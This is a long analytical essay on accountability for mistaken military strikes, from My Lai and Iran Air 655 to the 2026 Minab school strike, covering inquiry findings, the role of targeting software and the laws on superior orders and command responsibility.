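Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon and shot many of the victims himself, told his court-martial that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it. The judge instructed the jury that such an order would be no defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. (Congress used the same phrase in 2005 when it wrote a defence for interrogators.) In 1971 the jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people, and he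 received a life sentence.

No officer above him was convicted. The brigade's first inquiry had reported that about 20 civilians died by accident. The Army did not investigate seriously until 1969, after a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to Congress and other officials about what he had heard. Lieutenant General William Peers then found that officers up to division level had ignored or concealed the killings. The Army charged 14 officers over the cover-up but tried only the brigade commander, who was acquitted at a court-martial. Medina was acquitted at a separate court-martial. The division commander lost a rank and a medal without a trial.

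Within days of Calley's sentencing, President Nixon moved him from a military prison to house arrest. Officials cut his sentence twice, and he was free after about three and a half years.

Calley's case was the easiest of the six to judge because he could see the people he was killing. The other five attacks were mistakes, and most of the people who approved them thought they were attacking an enemy.

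### What Aegis showed and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. According to the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking. Two other accounts do not exactly fit this finding. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the plane correctly and the crew overruled it.

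Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's data tapes show that the plane climbed steadily, stayed inside a civilian air corridor and transmitted a civilian code.

The F-14 label came from a sailor. He used a separate control to request identification codes from aircraft in the area around Bandar Abbas, and he briefly received a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The control didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that mistaken label into Aegis, which then displayed it. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label.

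A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the plane was descending and speeding up, although the readout at his station would have shown it climbing. A medical team that studied the crew suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led him to misperceive the data. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout directly in front of him, and said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who had made it.

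The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on what his staff told him. The large screens in the control room couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers told the commander of the American task force that he intended to shoot down an F-14, and the commander agreed, provided that Rogers warned the plane first. The commander relied on the ship's identification of the plane, so his approval added no check on whether it was correct. Rogers fired after the warnings went unanswered.

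The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistakes had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. He gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified plane was heading for his ship from a military airfield during a battle. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible and found no "culpable conduct" aboard the ship. The secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, followed Crowe's advice and had the letter withdrawn.

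Crowe's argument is reasonable for Rogers, who had less than a minute to make the final decision. It is weaker for the adviser, who could have checked the altitude at a glance. By Thompson's criteria, the adviser bears some responsibility, though his stress reduces it. Crowe was also not a detached reviewer, because he had told the public that the plane was diving and was outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found both claims false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

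The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor faced disciplinary action. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

### What Patriot classified and what its crews did

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent an electronic query, got no reply, accepted the system's classification and fired.

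The British inquiry, summarized in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, which belonged to several different organizations:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just the ones Iraq had. A Tornado descending to land met them.
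- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- One set of identification codes had not been loaded into the battery's equipment.
- The Tornado's own identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't reveal.
- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little training in recognizing false alarms.

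The other factors were the rules of engagement, the routes planned for returning aircraft and the instructions for flying without a working identification system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have gone against their training. The inquiry made 12 recommendations, and no culprit is named in its published summary. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

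Eleven days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched by itself. If that is right, this case is the closest of these to Sparrow's robot aircraft, although people had still chosen the automatic mode and given the order that made it dangerous.

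The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face in Iraq. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust the system would have little reason to suspect that so many alarms were false.

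There is no public record of either Patriot crew being punished. In the Tornado case this seems fair, since the crew did what its training and rules required. The people who set the criteria and wrote the rules are harder to excuse, but the inquiry's summary doesn't identify them or state what they knew.

### Hawija and the borrowed intelligence

Far more offices reviewed the Dutch airstrike of June 2015 on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the people in them had days to consider it. Planners had expected the strike to kill no civilians. A Dutch commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager traced the approvals (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

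American intelligence agencies confirmed that the site was a bomb factory. The CIA agreed but noted a risk to the "adjacent residential neighbourhood". On 28 May a working group sent the target forward. The next afternoon a coordination board validated it, and the only concern it listed about civilian damage was some neighbouring warehouses. Three hours later the American commander, Lieutenant General Terry, approved the target for a strike as soon as possible. Two deputy commanders signed off on 31 May, and an Iraqi officer recalled that he and the headquarters in Baghdad had approved it too.

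The mission then needed Dutch approval. Two officers known as red card holders could refuse a strike on behalf of the Netherlands. They objected to the planned time of nine in the evening, when people would be outdoors in the cool air, and got it moved to just before midnight. But they didn't know about the CIA's warning. One told the commission that there had been no residential area within a few hundred metres, but US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) recorded one about 500 feet (150 metres) to the north. The two officers and a Dutch liaison officer disagreed about which of them had attended the working group, each naming someone else.

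The commander of the Dutch detachment trusted the board completely. He told the commission that if the Americans said a target was good enough, the Netherlands would attack it.

The bombs set off a huge store of explosives in the factory. The commission counted at least 70 civilian deaths, and *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the Dutch peace organization PAX, puts the number at 85 or more. The American investigation found that nobody had broken any policy or procedure. The method for estimating civilian harm leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can reliably predict them, and commanders are told to bear the extra risk in mind. Investigators also looked at 13 other strikes on bomb factories and found no similar damage. A targeting chief wrote "I do not think that anyone could have predicted" the size of the explosion, according to documents quoted by The Intercept (2022).

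The commission was more critical, concluding that the American commander had consciously taken a risk, and that the Dutch had too, by joining the campaign with too few of the right people at the headquarters that handled targets. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) quotes the commission's view that a proper staff could have judged the American intelligence more carefully. The commission did not say that this would have prevented the deaths, and it left the question of lawfulness to the courts. It also praised the red card holders for changing the time. But according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the Dutch officer with the veto knew the danger could exceed the estimate.

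Much of the Dutch scandal concerned what happened after the airstrike. Within hours the detachment commander telephoned the ministry to say that civilians might have died. But according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), he ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm on his official report because he had no hard evidence. On 9 June the defence minister and senior officials watched footage that, the commission later concluded, must have made it clear that civilian deaths were extremely likely. The minister then misinformed parliament, and the public did not learn that the Dutch had dropped the bombs until journalists proved it four years later.

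In 2025 the ministry found a video, from the morning after the strike, that it had told the commission no longer existed. A second commission found no sign that anyone had hidden it deliberately. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026) also reports on an investigation of the detachment commander, in which three outside experts cleared him completely because Dutch commanders had always recorded on their forms only what they or a partner could observe. That practice made the forms of little use for reporting suspicions, which they asked about. Just one of more than 500 mentioned suspected civilian deaths.

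Nobody in the Netherlands is known to have lost their position or been charged over the Hawija strike. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the government denied liability but agreed to a €4 million scheme for the area after a vote in parliament. The defence minister went to Hawija in January 2026 to apologize.

### A hospital in Kunduz and a car in Kabul

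On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

US Central Command's inquiry, released in April 2016, described a long series of errors. The aircraft took off early without a full briefing, and some of its communications failed. Its intended target was an intelligence building that the Taliban had taken. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed at an empty field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description, which was the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with its choice. A Special Forces officer on the ground authorized the attack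 although he could see neither building. Just before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the no-strike list.

The inquiry concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative measures such as removal from command, reprimands and counselling, but none faced criminal charges. MSF asked for an independent investigation and never got one.

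On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours because they believed its driver was planning another attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike that an American commander authorized killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after The New York Times had investigated.

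The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes). The footage showed a child about two minutes before the missile launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Two senior commanders recommended no punishment, and the secretary of defense accepted their recommendation.

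### The six cases side by side

| Case | Who approved what | What failed | What the inquiry found | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai, 1968 | Commanders approved an attack on an enemy battalion; Calley claimed an order to kill everyone | Soldiers murdered villagers, and officers hid it | Crimes, and a cover-up up to division level | One lieutenant convicted and freed early; a general demoted |
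| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain decided to fire, and the task force commander agreed | The crew misreported an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly | Errors but no culpable conduct | One letter of censure, later withdrawn |
| Patriot, 2003 | The crew fired on the Tornado under self-defence rules; the second launch was reportedly automatic | The system classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Eight contributory factors in the Tornado case | No known punishment |
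| Hawija, 2015 | American boards and commanders approved the target; Dutch officers accepted it | Intelligence missed a large store of explosives | The US found no breach; the Dutch found conscious risks and poor staffing | Apologies and a compensation scheme, no known punishment |
| Kunduz, 2015 | An officer on the ground authorized an attack on another building | The crew picked the wrong building, and headquarters missed the match | Breaches of the rules and the law of war, but no war crime | Administrative measures against 16 people |
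| Kabul, 2021 | A strike commander approved an attack on a supposed bomber | Analysts misread an aid worker's movements | Errors but no violation of law | No punishment |

### Where the punishment fell

In three of the six cases (Iran Air 655, Patriot and Kabul), officials described many errors but found nobody culpable. The Hawija case was similar. The American inquiry found no breach, but the Dutch inquiry criticized several decisions. Bovens would expect roughly this pattern in complex organizations.

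Kunduz is the strongest evidence against treating this as inevitable. It involved at least as many small errors as the other cases, spread across an aircraft, a ground unit and a headquarters, yet the military disciplined 16 people without proving that anyone meant to attack a hospital. Filler could fairly say that the other inquiries might also have led to discipline, at least for the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes.

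Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone explains these cases less well, since officials excused both the Vincennes's crew and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It fits public discussion of the Vincennes better, because the leaked findings, as Time reported, blamed the operators instead of Aegis, although the operators were not punished. Calley is also a poor example of a crumple zone, because he had full control over what he did.

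Rank doesn't explain the outcomes well either. The only conviction was of a junior officer, but a general lost a rank over My Lai and another was among the 16 disciplined over Kunduz. Whether someone broke an existing rule seems to matter more. Investigators identified breaches at Kunduz. The Patriot crew followed rules that the British inquiry thought were bad, and the American planners at Hawija followed a method that left out the main danger. If an army disciplines only people who break its rules, those who follow bad rules go unpunished, and those who wrote them may never be investigated.

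The Navy removed the captain of the John S. McCain after a collision that killed ten American sailors, whereas Rogers kept his command after the deaths of 290 people on a foreign airliner. Combat may explain this difference better than the victims' nationality does, since officers under fire get more latitude than officers in peacetime. No punishment is known for the Patriot deaths either, though the victims were a British crew and an American pilot.

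### What outside pressure changed

Outsiders changed the official account in several of these cases. Without Ridenhour's letter, the Army might have kept its story of 20 accidental deaths at My Lai. Journalists exposed the Dutch role at Hawija and the mistake in Kabul. MSF's own staff witnessed the Kunduz attack, and MSF could prove that it had sent the coordinates, so the facts were hard to dispute.

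A corrected account often didn't lead to punishment. The military admitted who had died in Kabul but disciplined nobody. The Dutch investigations took more than a decade and led to apologies, money and new procedures, which matter to survivors but don't settle who was at fault.

Sometimes publicity protected the people involved. Crowe said he withdrew the letter to the air-defence adviser partly because the adviser's conduct was not culpable. He also said that such a letter is supposed to be private and not affect an officer's career, which was impossible after so much publicity. After Calley's conviction, the public mostly took his side, and Nixon intervened on his behalf within days.

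### The cases that nobody reconstructed

These six cases are not a fair sample of mistaken or unlawful attacks. Outsiders know about them because hundreds of people died, because the victims had governments or organizations behind them, or because someone kept asking what had happened. A strike that kills one family in a remote village seldom gets an inquiry like these. People are probably disciplined less often for such strikes than they were in these six cases, which is consistent with the American casualty files from Iraq and Syria.

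The known cases could also understate how often people are held accountable, because writers on accountability tend to pick cases in which nobody was punished, and armed forces may punish people without announcing it. Strikes that a careful reviewer stopped leave no victims and attract little attention, so lists of disasters don't show how often approval procedures work.

Some punishments are quick and public. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Most of the dead were foreigners, and their governments were demanding answers. In less than a week the Israeli army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more, which suggests that an army can quickly identify people to discipline when it has a strong enough reason to look.

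## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Israeli army disciplined officers within a week of the World Central Kitchen strike, but the Pentagon has been far slower to explain this one. Much of what outsiders know about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

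### A school beside a naval base

The school building used to belong to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation from July.

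From then on, fairly ordinary checks would have identified the school. A Reuters investigation quoted by Airwars (2026) found that its coloured walls were visible in satellite images from 2018 and that dozens of photographs of its pupils were online. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to 袁 (2026), who summarised the CNN investigation for the Chinese state news agency.

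Admiral Brad Cooper leads US Central Command, which directed the war. In May he told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). This is partly right. Satellite images in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) show the school and the base within the same outer walls. But the school had been behind its own fence for about ten years.

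### The note that planners never saw

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and added that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school.

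Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews may have made the error harder to catch by giving planners more reason to trust the record.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees the target database. It dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office criticized the system in 2020. The agency's leaders therefore had good reason to expect errors of this kind, even if none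 of them had heard of Minab.

### How the target won approval

Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early report based on two people briefed on the preliminary findings.

Three sources told CNN, for an investigation published in July, that the old target database and its planned replacement both had warnings telling users to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", as Common Dreams reports.

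袁 describes the pressure behind this decision. As war approached, Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for more targets. Analysts didn't have time to update the data on every target, so they began with "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that seemed to pose the greatest danger to American forces. When the war began, many "low-tier" targets, including the school, still had old data.

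The analysts' choice was sensible, but bombing the targets they hadn't reached is harder to justify. A fixed building would still have been there a few days later, and planners had already ranked it less urgent. Commanders may have wanted to hit the whole base before its personnel could leave, but that would have been a reason to move the base up the analysts' list.

It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional under current doctrine. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

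Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers usually check a fixed target one last time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that they can have software compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd. But reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to ask for the comparison. After the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Looking at a recent satellite image was surely feasible.

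The school may not have been the only such mistake. An Associated Press analysis found that other places struck the same day also had civilian features visible from the air, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

A school should be on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Hegseth cut the staff. An anonymous former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

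The cuts to the centre removed people who might have found the error, but nobody has shown that they would have checked the Minab record in time. Congress ordered the centre's creation in late 2022, when the analyst's note was already three years old, and the record remained wrong while the centre was at full strength. The stronger criticism is that Hegseth stopped work on a list that his own staff knew was unreliable, and the Pentagon then used it in a war.

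### The missiles and the dead

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. The school called one mother at 11:08. Her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile hit, and he and their daughter died.

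A teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and another hit the building less than a minute later. Staff had moved some children to the prayer room for safety, and a missile struck there too. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three attacks.

NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded that the school was probably hit in a precision strike on the neighbouring base. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting that base the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The Navy launches them from ships far from the target, so the crew couldn't have seen the children.

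Estimates of the number of dead differ:

| Whose figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, from victims it identified by name | At least 157, including 123 children |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by The Guardian | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | At least 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |
| Iranian officials, as quoted by Stewart and Ali | More than 175 |

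The prosecutor's figure is fairly credible because it nearly matches Airwars' independent count and is lower than the 168 his government had been using. An official had little to gain by reducing a number that Iran's football team wore on pins to the World Cup. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many news reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

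Even the lower figures would make this the US military's deadliest mistake for civilians since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

### What part AI played

American forces used AI in the campaign. Cooper said they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. These accounts don't establish whether Maven was involved in the strike on the school.

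Reports also differ about what the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, and says Maven itself is the system that can suggest and rank targets.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said the base had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

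The point about the old list is persuasive and fits what other officials said about the database. But these sources were mostly describing how the military normally handles such targets, not what happened to this one. The claim that AI would have caught the error also depends on what data the AI used. Software that searched the web or compared recent images might have found the school, but software that used only the target database would have repeated the mistake.

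AI could also have contributed without choosing the school. If Maven drew on the old entry and ranked it alongside well-checked targets, an officer might have trusted the entry more. Faster software lets a force attack more targets, which leaves less time to analyze each one unless the force hires more analysts. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal counted over 3,000 targets hit in the first days and warned that human oversight was underfunded.

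Jack Shanahan, a retired general and founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that people might come to rely too much on machines and cut short their own reviews. But he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Particle.news reports that the Pentagon's inquiry is considering whether bad data fed into AI systems led commanders to approve the strike, but the Pentagon has not published an answer.

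### An investigation without a published result

Within a week of the strike, on 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial American inquiry had found U.S. forces likely responsible. Two days later President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. On 11 March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault, and two people confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the early evidence pointed that way. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the military then opened a formal investigation.

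The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. In June the investigation was still in its "final stages", according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

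After an important strike, analysts normally carry out a battle damage assessment in two stages. They first establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged. Later, usually at the DIA, they study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the second stage by early July. His sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

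A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced the DIA's review. This is a reasonable defence, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own mistake. But another source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time, and that the investigators could have used the DIA's work as evidence. The source thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage. A year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth and the White House were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job.

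Central Command also let only a handful of officers read the interviews with people involved in the strike. It may have had good reasons to hide them from Iran or the press. But American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, and the interviews could have helped them avoid the same mistake.

On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't received enough information. On 24 July Kaine sent Hegseth seven questions, including who still had to sign off on the report.

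Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone could write a conclusive report.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been almost finished for months. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released it. It is also unclear whether anyone has been punished. The July accounts by CNN, Reuters and the Associated Press mention no disciplinary action, but the military doesn't always announce it.

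### Where each view would place responsibility

People who blame organizations would look mainly at the years before the strike. An analyst recorded the truth where planners couldn't see it, reviewers renewed the old entry, and officials tolerated unconnected databases. The US official who defended the delay to Cohen also described failures that went back years and involved several layers. This resembles the example of the three offices and the reopened community centre, except that at Minab the databases reportedly contained warnings that the information was old. If so, Braham and van Hees would probably call the case fragmentation rather than a void. Whoever bypassed the warnings is responsible for using old data, although they did not mean to attack a school.

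How much blame the officers who saw the warnings deserve depends on what the warnings said. A general notice about every Iranian target wouldn't have identified which building had changed, and officers who saw it on thousands of records might have stopped noticing it. The full report would need to show whether this building's record carried a warning, who saw it, who allowed the strike to go ahead without an update, and what each reviewer since 2019 had looked at. Missing the fence after studying new images is more forgivable than renewing the entry without looking.

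This case gives the least support to the view that the machine creates the gap. Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that chooses its own target, and these missiles flew to coordinates that officers had created. Matthias worried about machines whose work nobody can check, but a recent photograph would have exposed this error. Maven's logs could still change this conclusion. If they showed that the software had picked the building from the old list, ranked it highly and left out the warning that the information was old, then the officer who approved the target would have seen a more convincing record than the one in the database, and the people who designed and tested Maven would share the blame. If they showed that staff had used Maven only to choose the missile, the software would have had little to do with the mistake.

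Defenders of the chain of command would start with the commander who approved the target. Filler would blame a commander who didn't know whether the data was reliable. A commander who ignored a warning would have trouble meeting even the Pentagon's more lenient standard. Responsibility might also extend to Pentagon leaders, who reportedly demanded more targets. In that case, the people deciding when to publish the report would have a personal interest in its findings.

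To separate the commander's share of responsibility from the analysts', the report would have to include the orders that set the number of targets and the deadline for supplying them, and record whether anyone asked for more time. If analysts asked and a superior refused, that superior knowingly took the risk. If nobody asked, the best evidence of why is probably in the interviews that Central Command has restricted.

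## Whom existing law can reach

Even if the Pentagon's report on Minab named everyone who renewed the old record or bypassed a warning, a court would still need a law to judge them under. A prosecutor could charge people for their own acts or commanders for their subordinates' crimes. Victims could seek compensation from the state that carried out the strike or from a company that supplied its software. All four routes work badly when the people involved thought they were attacking an enemy.

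An army can break the laws of war without any of its members being guilty of a war crime. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, separates three questions that people tend to merge in public debate: whether a strike broke the laws of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether a particular person is guilty of that crime.

### Orders and intent

Following orders is rarely a defence to a war crime. In 1950, after the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, the UN's International Law Commission stated in Nuremberg Principle IV that a superior's order doesn't relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible". The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order excuses a war crime only if the accused had a legal duty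 to obey it and didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

An order to shoot captured villagers, like the one Calley claimed to have received, is manifestly unlawful. An order to hit coordinates listed as a barracks is not manifestly unlawful, even if the building turns out to be a school. The defense of superior orders does not cover an officer who relied on a program's recommendation, because the program is not a superior and did not give an order.

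Most people in an approval chain will never need this defence, because they lack the intent that the main offence requires. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, including schools. An officer who knows a building is a school and approves a strike on it has that intent. An officer who notices a playground in a photograph, realizes the building may be a school and approves the strike anyway is reckless. An officer who never opens the photograph, although any careful colleague would have, is negligent.

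The ICC would probably convict only the officer who knew, because, as Bo notes, war crimes of this kind require direct intent. But in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes recklessness, though not negligence, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The officer who saw the playground might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not the ICC's. The officer who never looked would not be guilty of this crime under either. Bo also found that, as of 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

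Ordinary military law can punish negligence. Just Security suggests using Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The penalties are much lighter than for a war crime, and Just Security adds that Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, which would exclude a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The prosecutor also has to tie the failure to one person, which is difficult when several offices have renewed the same record over several years.

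### Commanders and other people's crimes

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the ICC can try;
2. they did so because the commander failed to control them properly;
3. the commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known;
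4. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.

Under the Rome Statute, an officer can be held responsible for a crime they should have known about, a standard close to negligence. The Statute reserves a stricter test for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Just Security describes this stricter test as the one for commanders.

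Article 28 applies to commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes. It doesn't cover a commander merely for failing to ask how old a target record was. If the staff honestly believed the building was a barracks, they committed no war crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent. The use of software doesn't change this, because a machine can't commit a crime.

Courts have disagreed about how much to expect of a distant commander. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had neither ordered the killings nor known about them. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in 1946, holding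 that a commander must take appropriate measures within his power to protect civilians. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the crimes and that the United States was condemning him for chaos its own forces had caused.

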